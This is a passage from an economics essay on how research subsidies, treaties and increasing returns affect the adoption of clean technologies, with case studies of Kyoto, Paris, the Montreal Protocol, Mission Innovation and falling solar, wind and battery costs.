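Barrett made an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful to each country as others adopt them. His later presentation *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) uses shipping as an example. Ships could run on ammonia made with hydrogen, but engines, ships and ports would all have to change, so the switch would be expensive for a single country. It would cost less once most ports supplied the fuel.

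Suppose that in the ten-country example the cost of adopting starts at 4 and falls by 0.4 for every other country that adopts. A country that expects seven others to adopt faces a cost of 1.2, which is more than its own benefit of 1, so it stays out. If it expects eight, the cost is 0.8 and it adopts too. Once all ten have adopted, each pays 0.4 and has no reason to abandon the technology. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each country wants to adopt if enough others do.

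A treaty for such a technology needs no punishments. It can commit members to switching only once eight countries have joined. Joining is then safe because no country has to switch alone, and once the eight switch, the other two follow in their own interest. Research can make this easier without bringing the initial cost below 1. If it cuts the starting cost from 4 to 2.5, four adopters are enough to make switching worthwhile for everyone else. Barrett therefore sees research as strategic, because it can change which game countries are playing as well as lower their costs. He adds that countries may still have to share the cost of the research if its benefits exceed that cost for all of them together but not for any one alone.

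Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, argue that climate negotiations have a "tipping set", a group of countries whose switch would bring in all the others. But moving first can be expensive. Barrett cites an estimate that Norway's promotion of electric cars cost about €1,370 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Countries may also not move at all if they doubt that others will follow. Narita and Wagner, in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, show that increasing returns make full adoption self-enforcing but also make it harder to predict whether anyone will adopt the technology.

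How far this exception applies depends on whether the technology becomes more valuable as it spreads. A shared fuel or charging standard does, but a chimney filter works no better when the neighbours have one too. The filter may still cost less if their purchases have helped manufacturers learn to produce it more cheaply.

### Research that makes adoption cheaper

Hoel and de Zeeuw's *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2010) found that cooperation is possible without increasing returns. It dropped the assumption that research leaves the cost of adoption fixed. In its model, more research lowers that cost, and enough research can lower it to the benefit that a single country gets from adopting the technology. It also changed the order of events, so that countries decide whether to join a treaty before they do the research.

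The model can have two outcomes without any treaty. In one, nobody funds research and nobody adopts. In the other, each country pays an equal share of the research needed to bring the adoption cost down to 1, and then all of them adopt. No country withdraws its share, because without it the research would fall short and nobody would adopt. With ten countries, this second outcome is possible as long as the research costs no more than 90, or 9 each. At 90, each country receives 10, pays 9 for research and 1 for adoption, and breaks even.

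The 2009 working paper gives an example with 20 countries in which the cost of adoption is 225 divided by total research spending. The results differ greatly between arrangements:

| Arrangement | Research spending | Cost of adopting | Countries that adopt | Average gain per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cooperate fully | 67 | 3.4 | 20 | 13.3 |
| No treaty, equal shares of research | 225 | 1 | 20 | 7.75 |
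| Treaty of 16 | 60 | 3.75 | 16 | 10 |
| Treaty of 10 | 47 | 4.7 | 10 | 5.3 |

If countries could rely on each other to adopt the technology, they would spend 67 on research and stop there, because further research would cost more than it saved. Without a treaty, they have to spend more than three times as much to make each country want to adopt it for its own sake. An agreement is then unnecessary, but the countries gain a little over half of what they could have gained with one.

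Being able to fall back on an arrangement without a treaty also helps hold a large treaty together. Each member of the treaty of 16 gains 8.5, while the four outsiders gain 16 each, so a member might want to leave. But if one did, the remaining 15 would each gain only about 7.25 from the treaty, less than the 7.75 they could get without it. They would dissolve the treaty, and the leaver would lose its free ride. Without the fallback, the only stable treaty would have ten members, each gaining about 0.5.

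This is a fragile basis for policy. Hoel and de Zeeuw assume that countries are identical and know exactly what research will achieve. They also assume that no country can leave the treaty once the research is finished, which is why members of the treaty of 16 adopt at a cost of 3.75 for an individual benefit of 1. A real treaty would have to enforce that commitment. If bringing the adoption cost down to 1 takes too much research (more than 380 in the 20-country case), the fallback disappears and the result is as pessimistic as Barrett's. The disagreement is therefore largely a practical one about whether affordable research can make the technology cheap enough for one country to want it.

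Countries also benefit by different amounts, so a cost low enough for some to adopt may be too high for others. In the ten-country example, a country whose own benefit was 0.7 would not adopt at a cost of 0.8. *Technology Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2013) models a group that cooperates on research but leaves each country to choose its own emissions. In this model, if some countries become willing to pay more for emissions cuts, the group that funds the research stays the same size or shrinks, and total emissions may go up or down.

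### Why countries may still not fund the research

If the research costing 5 had only a 50 per cent chance of success, a country funding it alone could expect a benefit of 4.6, which is less than the cost, so two countries would have to share the funding. *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology* (Jaakkola and van der Ploeg, 2017) models a breakthrough that arrives at an unknown date and becomes more or less likely depending on the world's accumulated research. If that research gives an arrival rate of 5 per cent a year, for instance, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is about 39 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent raises that chance to about 63 per cent.

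Each country in this model free rides by setting its carbon price too low and spending too little on research, which increases warming and delays the breakthrough. Each also has a strategic reason to pollute more and invest less now, because this pushes the others to do more later. In Jaakkola and van der Ploeg's simulations, this strategic effect can be very strong.

They also consider countries that cooperate on research but not on carbon prices. If a breakthrough displaces the most fossil fuel when that fuel is cheap, these countries spend more on research than would be best if they cooperated on both, because research has to make up for the missing carbon price. If each extra tonne of carbon does the same damage, and countries can adjust their research immediately, the prospect of a breakthrough doesn't change the best carbon price today.

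Countries have more reason to contribute to research if contributors get better access to the results. In Rubio's model, members of a technology agreement pool all their research, while outsiders benefit from only part of it. Suppose a clean technology takes ten units of research, and ten members each do one. A country that leaves and can use only a fifth of the other nine units has to do 8.2 units itself. If it can use nine-tenths of them, it has to do only 1.9. Rubio finds that an agreement including every country is stable if climate damage is severe enough to justify a zero-emissions technology and little of the research leaks to outsiders. This is more hopeful than Barrett's result, because countries cooperate fully when they have a lot to gain.

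But a group that keeps its research to itself makes the safe technology more expensive for everyone else. In the ten-country example, the lone funder gains 4.2 only because the other nine get the technology cheaply and adopt it. If they had to repeat the research, the funder would lose most of that benefit. Secrecy helps keep members in the agreement but makes the technology less likely to spread, so a country that mainly wants worldwide adoption has reason to give its results away.

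In the example, licence fees would not cover a private inventor's research costs. Once adoption costs 0.8, a country will pay at most 0.2 for a licence, so the inventor can collect at most 2 from all ten countries for research that cost 5. *Technology Treaties and Climate Change* (Gersbach and Riekhof, 2019) proposes a treaty that would increase the inventor's income, alongside an international market in emissions permits, where firms buy and sell the right to pollute. Each country would give a fixed share of its permits to an international agency, which would auction them and use the money to multiply the successful inventor's licence revenue. A multiple of more than 2.5 would make the research in the example profitable.

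To receive the extra money, the inventor would have to offer the technology to every firm at the same price. The price would have to be low enough for firms to adopt the technology even in the country with the least to gain. The agency would pay only for technology that firms adopted, so it would not have to choose a winning design in advance.

Gersbach and Riekhof find that, when the number of permits is fixed, auctioning a larger share brings more firms into research and makes a breakthrough more likely. Governments might respond by issuing more permits, which would offset some of the benefit. In their model, however, governments would issue fewer if research is expensive but could greatly reduce the cost of cutting emissions, and if the permit price responds in a suitable way. This arrangement is less demanding than a treaty on emissions targets because each country could still choose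 its own limit. But countries would have to agree to set up the permit market and hand over a share of the permits.

Governments that expect to negotiate a treaty later have a further reason to do less research beforehand. Rubio reviews work by the economist Bård Harstad and others on this hold-up problem, which is similar to the one that vaccine makers faced. Suppose adopting a technology costs a country 4 and benefits it by 1, so that under a future treaty other countries would pay it 3 to adopt. If the country first spends 2 on research that lowers its own adoption cost to 1, the others no longer have to pay it anything. The research saves the world 1 overall but leaves the country 2 worse off.

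In a model by Battaglini and Harstad, countries sign agreements that cover emissions but not investment, and they face the hold-up problem each time they negotiate. Only large groups commit to agreements long enough to avoid it, which gives countries a reason to join. Helm and Schmidt find, by contrast, that research before the talks makes free riding more attractive. The hold-up problem matters most for a technology that will still need an agreement after the research. If research brings the technology's cost below each country's own benefit from it, other countries have much less to bargain over.

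### When one holdout is enough

We have assumed so far that each adoption does the same amount of good, however many others there are. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions to a public good do not always add up this way. Sometimes only the smallest contribution counts. If ten farms each maintain a stretch of the same flood bank, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. In other cases only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories look for the same vaccine, one success may be enough for everybody.

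Climate policy depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it. Research is closer to the vaccine example, because repeating a discovery adds little, although many projects build on each other. Preventing a disaster that any single developer of a dangerous technology could cause is more like maintaining the flood bank.

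In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected people to free ride least when the weakest contribution determined the outcome and most when only the best one did, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A farmer who neglects his part of a flood bank floods his own land too, while a laboratory can hope that another will find the vaccine. The result is encouraging about shared dangers, but only if each party loses more from its own neglect than it saves, which may not be true of a developer that expects a large reward for finishing first.

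Suppose ten AI developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 per cent. A safeguard that cuts each developer's risk to 0.1 per cent reduces that chance to 1.0 per cent if all ten adopt it. If one refuses, the chance is 2.9 per cent, and the holdout accounts for about 70 per cent of the remaining risk.

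Still, nine adopters have removed most of the original danger. When risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, so a subsidy that reaches nine developers out of ten is worth a lot. The holdout accounts for most of the total risk when it is much more dangerous than the others, like the developer with a 50 per cent risk in the first section. Even if the holdout's risk were only 20 per cent, the total would be 20.7 per cent, which is higher than the total when nobody had the safeguard.

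The price at which developers adopt the safeguard unaided depends on what they themselves would lose in a disaster. Suppose each of the ten would lose 100. If none of the others has the safeguard, adopting it lowers a developer's expected loss by about 1.6. If all the others have it, the reduction is about 1.9, because the others are then less likely to cause the disaster anyway. If the safeguard costs less than 1.6, all ten adopt it without an agreement. If it costs between 1.6 and 1.9, a developer adopts it only if it expects enough of the others to do so. Above 1.9, none adopts it, even though each adoption would also protect the other nine and everyone else in the world.

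These figures apply when all ten developers expect to lose the same amount in the disaster. If one developer expects to lose only 20, the safeguard is worth less than 0.4 to it, and it won't adopt the safeguard until the price falls below 0.4. A subsidy may therefore be needed most for the developer that cares least about safety.

### Conditions for doing without an agreement

A lower cost can replace an agreement on adoption under these conditions:

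- Each adopter's own benefit exceeds its own cost. A fall from 4 to 1.5 is not enough if the benefit is 1, however much everyone would gain together.
- The cost stays that low after the subsidy ends, or somebody is willing to keep paying.
- One country gains enough to fund the research alone, after allowing for the chance that it fails. Otherwise several have to agree to share the bill, even if nobody has to agree on adoption.
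- Licence fees and secrecy leave the technology cheap enough for others to adopt.
- If the technology becomes cheap only as it spreads, enough countries adopt it early to make it worthwhile for the rest. They may need an agreement to start together, but not one to make them continue.
- Adoption by most countries or developers removes most of the harm. If one holdout could still cause a disaster, the cost has to be low enough for the one that values safety least.
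- Adopters do not use the safer technology as a reason to take greater risks.
- The cost falls before the harm becomes irreversible.

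## What did climate treaties achieve, and why did some propose research instead?

The models in the previous section predict that a treaty on emissions will either attract few members or require little of them. Since 1987 governments have made three large agreements on gases that damage the atmosphere. The two on greenhouse gases fit the prediction fairly well, but the one on gases that destroy the ozone layer does not.

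### Kyoto's limits

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries only. As a group, they promised that their emissions in 2008–2012 would be 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level. China, India and other developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty. A government that found cuts expensive at home could buy spare permits from another country or, through the Clean Development Mechanism, credits from projects that reduced emissions in poorer countries. A country that missed its target could bargain away the penalty in the next round of talks. According to Prins and Rayner's *The Wrong Trousers*, a fierce critique of the treaty, concessions had reduced the promised cut to about 2 per cent by 2007.

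It is hard to tell how much the treaty changed, because the countries that accepted limits may have meant to cut emissions anyway. A country can also meet its limit by closing a factory and importing the same goods from a country that has no limit, which economists call carbon leakage. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) traced the carbon emitted in making traded goods and found that Kyoto limits raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without limits by around 8 per cent.

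The same two economists also used membership of the International Criminal Court to isolate Kyoto's effect. Governments that like international agreements tend to join both, but belonging to the court gives a country no reason to cut emissions. The economists estimated that Kyoto cut domestic emissions in the committed countries by about 7 per cent but did not reduce those countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions caused by everything a country consumes, wherever they occur. They concluded that the effect on world emissions was at best zero.

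Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes and imports as much carbon as it exports, so its carbon footprint is also 100. It closes a steelworks that emits 7 tonnes and buys the steel from an equally dirty plant abroad. Its domestic emissions fall to 93, but its footprint stays at 100 and world emissions do not change. If the foreign plant is dirtier than the old one, world emissions rise.

Other estimates are more favourable to the treaty. An earlier analysis on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, put the domestic savings between zero and 9 per cent, depending on the statistical model. At the median estimate, extra imports cancelled about 40 per cent of the savings, which would leave a small benefit for the world. The results also depend on how economists treat eastern Europe, where emissions had collapsed along with heavy industry before Kyoto existed. Felbermayr (2018)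 later stressed in a presentation that the treaty had affected outcomes even though nobody enforced it. So a promise does change governments' behaviour somewhat. But a limit on some countries makes dirty production more profitable in the others, whereas a cheaper clean technology doesn't give steelworks a reason to move.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government instead writes its own pledge and revises it every five years. Almost every country joined, and the agreement has no penalty for missing a pledge or for leaving.

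*Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), compares these pledges with the agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. UNEP projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C this century if every government keeps its pledge, and 2.8°C under the policies in place. Both projections were about 0.3°C lower than a year earlier, but changes of method account for 0.1°C of that drop, according to *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel about another 0.1°C.

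President Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, President Biden rejoined it the following year, and Trump then gave notice of a second withdrawal, effective in January 2026. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* says that UNEP's projection also includes the effect of his domestic policies, which favour fossil fuels. Trump's opponents had little to use against either withdrawal because the agreement has no penalty for leaving.

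UNEP nevertheless credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in the ten-year fall in projected warming and in the growth of renewable energy (Balkan Green Energy News, *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*, 2025). That may be right, but nobody can observe the same ten years without the agreement, and solar panel prices fell steeply throughout. Cheaper technology probably caused some of the improvement that UNEP attributes to diplomacy.

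### Why the ozone treaty worked

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. These gases destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFC production, and later amendments banned it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production has almost ended.

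One reason was that staying out was expensive. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop importing products that contained them. In the ten-country example from the previous section, adopting the safe technology costs a country 4 and brings it a benefit of 1, so it loses 3 by adopting. If each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.5, then with six members the outsider loses 3 either way, and with seven it does better to join. If research has already cut the cost of adopting from 4 to 2.5, four members are enough, so a cheaper substitute allows a smaller group to start the process.

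The ban on trade also limited leakage, because a CFC factory that moved to a country outside the treaty would have lost its customers in member countries.

Poorer countries also objected that richer ones had caused most of the damage and owned the substitutes. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the richer members also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional cost of switching. China and India, which had stayed out, joined in 1991 and 1992.

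Substitutes for CFCs and the rules limiting CFCs developed together. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for alternatives in the 1970s, when American regulation seemed likely, and cut the work back in the early 1980s, when it no longer did. In 1986, with an international agreement in prospect, the company said it could have substitutes on sale in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without regulation. Once the producers had substitutes to sell, they had less reason to resist a ban, and governments tightened the limits several times in the following years.

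People who favour treaties conclude from this that a treaty should threaten countries that stay out, pay poor countries and let the coming ban prompt companies to develop the technology. Prins and Rayner argue instead that the ozone treaty was a poor model for climate policy. They call ozone depletion a "tame" problem, meaning one that is complicated but has a definite solution. A few multinational companies in a handful of countries made a small group of artificial gases, and the companies were confident of replacing them before the treaty took effect. Prins and Rayner call climate change a "wicked" problem, with no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare it solved. The diplomats who designed Kyoto copied the ozone treaty's structure, along with ideas from American sulphur trading and nuclear arms control, without asking whether carbon dioxide posed a similar problem to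 any of these.

Prins and Rayner are right that a ban on trade in CFCs affected refrigerators and spray cans, while a ban on trade in goods made with fossil fuels would affect almost everything. But DuPont's record fits their wider argument poorly. The company stopped looking for substitutes when the threat of regulation receded and resumed when it returned, so in this case the technology did not come first. They also cite a finding that is better evidence of Kyoto's weakness than of either theory. CFCs trap heat as well as destroying ozone, and the Montreal Protocol may have slowed warming by more than Kyoto would have done if every country had complied.

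### The case for putting research first

Prins taught at the London School of Economics and Rayner at Oxford. They accepted that climate change was urgent but thought a universal treaty was the wrong way to address it. Governments agree on less when more of them have to consent, and fewer than twenty countries produced about 80 per cent of emissions. A global carbon market also needs courts that can enforce its contracts, which no international body could provide.

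Prins and Rayner's best example of what can go wrong is HFC-23, a gas produced as a by-product of making a refrigerant. One kilogram warms the climate about as much as 12,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and destroying it is cheap. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could sell credits for destroying it. Prins and Rayner cite an estimate that the work cost $31 million a year and would earn the factories $800 million. Some factories could make almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant and so have more HFC-23 to destroy. Pull subsidies also pay for results, so a badly designed one could create a similar incentive.

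Meanwhile, governments' energy research budgets had fallen by 40 per cent since 1980. Europe alone needed to replace more than 200,000 megawatts of worn-out power stations by 2020, and without a competitive alternative it would build fossil-fuel plants that would run for fifty years. Prins and Rayner wanted the leading economies to spend as much on clean energy research as on military research, or about $80 billion a year in the United States. In principle this needed no treaty, because ten countries carried out 98 per cent of the world's energy research and each could start its own programme, ideally publishing the results. Limited agreements would help poorer countries get the technology. The rest would follow from competition, since companies want cheaper energy and governments want to depend less on imported oil and gas.

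Galiana and Green, two economists at McGill University in Montreal, proposed in 2009 to pay for such a programme with a charge of $5 on each tonne of carbon dioxide, doubling every decade. At $5 a tonne, a country that emits 5 billion tonnes a year, a little less than the United States did then, would raise $25 billion a year for research. The charge would at first be too low to change what anyone burns. Its main purpose is to provide income that scientists and companies can rely on. By the fifth decade it would reach $80, giving companies a reason to adopt the new technologies as they become ready. In McGill University's account, the two argued that governments cannot meet targets for cutting emissions because technology that could replace fossil fuels on the necessary scale does not yet exist.

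A group of fourteen writers that included Prins, Rayner, Galiana and Green made the fullest statement of the position after the failure in Copenhagen. Prins, Galiana and colleagues (2010), in *The Hartwell Paper*, set the goal of making clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels without a subsidy. Their reasoning starts from an identity named after the Japanese engineer Yoichi Kaya:

*C = P · (G/P) · (E/G) · (C/E)*

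*C* stands for carbon emissions, *P* for population, *G* for economic output and *E* for energy use. Emissions can therefore fall only if there are fewer people, people are poorer, the economy uses less energy per pound of output, or each unit of energy produces less carbon. No government will campaign for the first two. Efficiency helps, but the group expected the world's energy use to roughly triple by 2050 as poorer countries grew. If energy use triples while emissions halve, the carbon emitted per unit of energy has to fall to a sixth, a cut of 83 per cent (the paper says 87). If energy use only doubles, the cut is still 75 per cent. Either way, nearly all energy has to come from sources that emit almost no carbon, and poorer countries would not choose those sources while coal was cheaper.

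Prins and colleagues doubted that a high carbon price would produce the missing technology, because companies cannot easily patent basic research and voters will not accept a high price for long. The price in the European Union's carbon market had already crashed three times. They also doubted that governments could afford to subsidise expensive technology on a large scale. They calculated that the subsidy for wind power would rise to $20 billion a year if wind grew from 2 to 20 per cent of American electricity. They therefore proposed a low carbon tax to fund research, development and demonstration, with governments as early customers for the results. France had cut the carbon in its energy further than almost any other country by building nuclear power stations, which it did to depend less on foreign oil. The group advised looking for more political motives of this kind.

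Barrett (2009), another economist, also wanted a technological revolution but disagreed about how to start it. In *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution*, he calls a carbon price the most important element, because companies need it to develop new products as well as to use existing ones. He argues that public money should pay for the basic research that patents do not reward. He also rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, because in each of those one government built one thing for itself, while clean energy has to succeed in markets all over the world.

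His figures show how much the research-first group expected research to achieve. In 2009 nuclear power could compete with fossil fuels in the United States at a carbon price of a little over $27 a tonne. Wind power near Chicago needed $38, or $76 if the turbines stood further away, where the wind was less likely to drop everywhere at once. Galiana and Green's carbon charge would not pass $38 for thirty years. Until then, falling costs would have to close almost the whole gap between clean power and fossil fuels.

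Barrett had also argued for years that governments should negotiate about technologies and standards as well as quantities of emissions. His usual example is oil pollution from tankers, which used to rinse their tanks at sea. Early treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but nobody could watch a ship in mid-ocean. A later treaty required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which any port inspector can see. As more ports turned away ships without them, owners had to fit them to stay in business, wherever their ships were registered. An agreement of this kind needs little outside enforcement, but it works best where a technology has to cross borders or connect with other people's equipment, which a coal-fired power station does not.

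### The objections

In *Kyoto*, a reply in *Nature* to a short version of Prins and Rayner's argument, the climate scientist Schellnhuber called them "perfectly right and utterly wrong at the same time". He accepted most of their criticism of the treaty and agreed that energy research needed far more money. But he thought the world had only one or two decades to avert an unmanageable crisis, and that separate national efforts were unlikely to mobilise Russia, China and India in that time. Without a global deal, he argued, there would be too little pressure to develop clean technology and no common direction. He regarded the Kyoto treaty as a miserable first attempt, but saw no sense in abandoning a process that might lead to a better deal.

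Others doubted that anyone would buy the resulting technologies. The Environmental Defense Fund (2008), an American campaign group, cited evidence that a mandatory cap on emissions strengthened renewable energy companies. It also quoted chief executives who warned that private money would stay in conventional energy or remain uncommitted while carbon prices were uncertain. The economic models described earlier mostly support this objection. In one of them, research subsidies alone achieved 11 per cent of the possible benefit. The objection applies more strongly to Prins and Rayner's 2007 proposal, which relied on competition to spread the new technologies, than to the Hartwell plan, in which governments would buy them.

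The harshest critics suspected a pretext for delay. The Independent called the argument old political ideology rather than new science, and noted that George W. Bush and the Australian prime minister John Howard had long said similar things about Kyoto. John Q (2007), in *Prins and Rayner on Kyoto*, a post on an academic blog, wrote that busy readers could judge Prins and Rayner's whole article by its defence of a meeting of large polluters that the Bush administration had just held. Prins and Rayner were also careless with facts. They wrote that the International Energy Agency expected energy demand to double in 25 years, but Carbon Commentary's *Is Kyoto dead?* (2007) pointed out that the agency had forecast a rise of just over half.

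The Hartwell group's funding and membership gave some grounds for this suspicion. Two foundations and the Japanese steel and car manufacturers' associations helped to pay for its meeting, and one of the paper's authors represented the steel industry. The paper discloses all of this and says that the funders did not necessarily endorse its contents. Its proposals were hardly an excuse for doing nothing, since they called for new taxes and far more public spending. But a politician could easily adopt its criticism of Kyoto and ignore the proposed taxes and spending.

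### A pledge to double research

At the Paris conference in 2015, a group of governments including the United States launched Mission Innovation, whose members would seek to "double their investments in clean energy research & development over five years" (quoted in Mission Innovation, 2021). Their combined target was roughly $30 billion a year, according to Axios' *Energy research and development pledges are falling short* (2018).

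Mission Innovation's members missed their target of doubling spending on clean energy research. *Omission Innovation 2.0* (2019) found that by 2018 they had raised annual spending by $2.6 billion according to International Energy Agency data, or by $4.6 billion according to their own reports. The paper was published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that wants governments to spend more on energy research, so it had no reason to make the initiative look bad. ITIF's final count, in *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023), was worse. The 19 members with available data had increased their spending by 16 per cent in total, and only Britain had doubled it.

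Mission Innovation reports better results. It says that spending rose by $5.8 billion a year and that Britain, Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway doubled theirs. ITIF objects that the organisation neither publishes nor cites a source for its data. Even the official figure is a rise of just under 40 per cent on a starting level of about $15 billion, far short of a doubling.

The pledge avoided several of Kyoto's difficulties. Few countries had to take part, no industry had a reason to move abroad, and money in a national budget should be easier to count than tonnes of gas. But each government still paid the whole cost of its research and shared the results with everyone else, and none faced a penalty for spending less. Prins and Rayner had expected rivalry to overcome this. They may have been right about research close to making money, but the pledge covered work that companies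 would not fund on their own. Some of the increase might also have happened without the pledge.

The members' shortfall did less damage than free riding does in a treaty like Kyoto, because the research they funded did not drive any emissions abroad. But the shortfall means that a plan to replace an emissions treaty with research may still need governments to agree on who pays and how to check that they do. In 2022, a later group of sixteen countries and the European Commission promised $94 billion for large clean energy demonstration projects. Three years later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Global Clean Energy Technology Demonstration Challenge* found that progress was uneven at best, and that there was too little data to tell whether it was real.

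## What did subsidies for solar, wind and batteries achieve?

Governments missed the research target they set in Paris in 2015, but solar power became cheap anyway. Most of the public money for solar came from national programmes that no treaty required. Governments funded these programmes for their own reasons, such as dependence on imported oil, opposition to nuclear power at home or the hope of a new export industry.

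### How governments paid for solar power

The first important customer for solar panels was the American space programme, which in the late 1950s would pay almost any price for a light power source that needed no fuel. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019) describes how manufacturers then moved into larger and larger markets, where customers would pay less and less. They could do this partly because the technology works at any size. The largest solar installations are a billion times bigger than the smallest, so a company could sell cells for calculators long before anyone wanted a solar power station.

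After Arab oil producers cut off supplies in the 1970s, the American government funded a large solar research programme and bought panels itself. In 1980 a panel still cost about $29 per watt to make, in 2015 dollars, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). At that price, the panels for a small house's 3-kilowatt system would have cost $87,000. The government cut its solar budget in the 1980s, and for some years the main customers were niche buyers such as Japanese makers of pocket calculators.

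In 1994 Japan launched the first large programme to subsidise rooftop solar panels, with a rebate that shrank on a set schedule. The cost of an installation fell by more than 65 per cent over the following decade, according to MacroPolo (2021), a research group that studied the Chinese economy. The programme had reached about 200,000 households by the time it ended in 2005, PBS Wisconsin reports.

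Germany's support was much larger. Under a 2000 law, anyone who put up solar panels could sell the electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, an arrangement known as a feed-in tariff. The first owners received about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. A household whose panels produced 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year could count on about €1,500 a year, or about €30,000 over the contract, and a bank would lend against that income. People who installed panels later got lower rates, also fixed for twenty years.

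In his Econbrowser summary of *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet says that the German law quadrupled the world market and gave engineering firms a reason to design machines specifically for making solar panels. Manufacturers had often adapted equipment from the computer chip industry. PBS Wisconsin puts Germany's spending on price supports at about $200 billion. Electricity customers paid most of this through a surcharge on their bills, and kept paying the high early rates for two decades, long after new panels had become cheap.

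Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, bought the new machines and built enormous factories to supply the German market. When European demand weakened after the financial crisis, Chinese state banks lent the manufacturers billions of dollars, and in 2011 the government introduced its own feed-in tariff. China has been the largest market for solar panels since 2013.

Kavlak and colleagues give typical figures for three years in this history:

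| Year | Cost of making a panel, per watt | Annual output of a typical factory | Share of sunlight converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $29.07 | 1 megawatt | 8% |
| 2001 | $4.08 | 13 megawatts | 13% |
| 2012 | $1.08 | 1,000 megawatts | 15.2% |

The sequence was also slow. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, Nemet counts about 35 years in which governments did little with the technology. He thinks steadier support could have made solar power cheap 15 or 20 years earlier.

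### What solar, wind and batteries cost now

*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) gives the latest figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, an organisation of governments. Large solar farms finished in 2025 cost $0.67 per watt in total on average, less than it cost to make the panels alone in 2012. Developers installed more than 500 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, close to two-thirds of it in China.

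Analysts usually compare power stations by levelised cost, the total cost of building and running a plant divided by all the electricity it will produce. For new solar farms this averaged $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89 per cent less than in 2010. Excluding China, the average was $55. More than 90 per cent of the large renewable projects completed that year produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have.

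Two things make these prices look slightly better than they are. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 because Chinese companies had built too many factories and were selling at close to cost. Some of that fall came out of the companies' profits and may not last. Levelised cost also doesn't account for when power is produced, and solar panels produce nothing at night. Dardour and colleagues estimate that electricity from solar farms with enough batteries to supply power 95 per cent of the time costs just under $85 per megawatt-hour at good sites. Electricity from new gas plants costs close to $100 in Italy, Germany and Japan, but only $50 to $60 in countries with cheap gas.

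The wind industry also started small. From 1979 Denmark paid 30 per cent of the price of approved turbines. Farmers and local cooperatives bought most of them. The turbines were small, and manufacturers improved them a little with each model. American and German research programmes of the same period started with giant prototypes, which broke down and led to few sales. Onshore wind power now costs $33 per megawatt-hour on average, 71 per cent less than in 2010, and offshore wind power costs $78, down 63 per cent.

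Makers of camcorders, phones and laptops paid for much of the early development of lithium-ion batteries, which Sony first sold in 1991. Subsidies for electric cars in China, the United States and Europe later created a far larger market, and power companies now buy batteries from the same industry. Dardour and colleagues estimate that a large battery installation that can run for four hours costs about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, some 95 per cent less than in 2010. The cost fell by almost 30 per cent in 2025 alone.

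### How much of the fall was due to policy?

Sceptics suspect that general technical progress would have made solar power cheap even without subsidies. The fall in price is not enough to show whether they are right, because computer chips, which are also made from silicon, became cheaper over the same decades.

Kavlak and colleagues approached the question by breaking down the cost of a panel. In simplified form, their equation is:

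*C = (S + M + F) / (W · y)*

*C* is the cost per watt. For each panel, *S* is the cost of silicon, *M* is the cost of other materials such as glass, and *F* is the cost of running the factory. *W* is the panel's power in watts, and *y* is the share of panels made without faults. They assume that doubling a factory's size reduces *F* by about 17 per cent.

They then divide the fall in cost among the quantities that changed. Suppose a solar panel costs £200 to make and produces 100 watts, and its replacement costs £100 and produces 200 watts. The cost per watt falls from £2 to 50p. Either change alone would have halved the cost per watt, so they attribute half of the £1.50 saving to each.

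No single improvement caused most of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. Converting more sunlight into electricity accounted for 23 per cent of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21 per cent, and cheaper silicon for 16 per cent. The rest came from thinner and larger slices of silicon, bigger factories and fewer faulty panels. Bigger factories caused 8 per cent of the fall before 2001 but 36 per cent afterwards, when Germany and then China were expanding the market.

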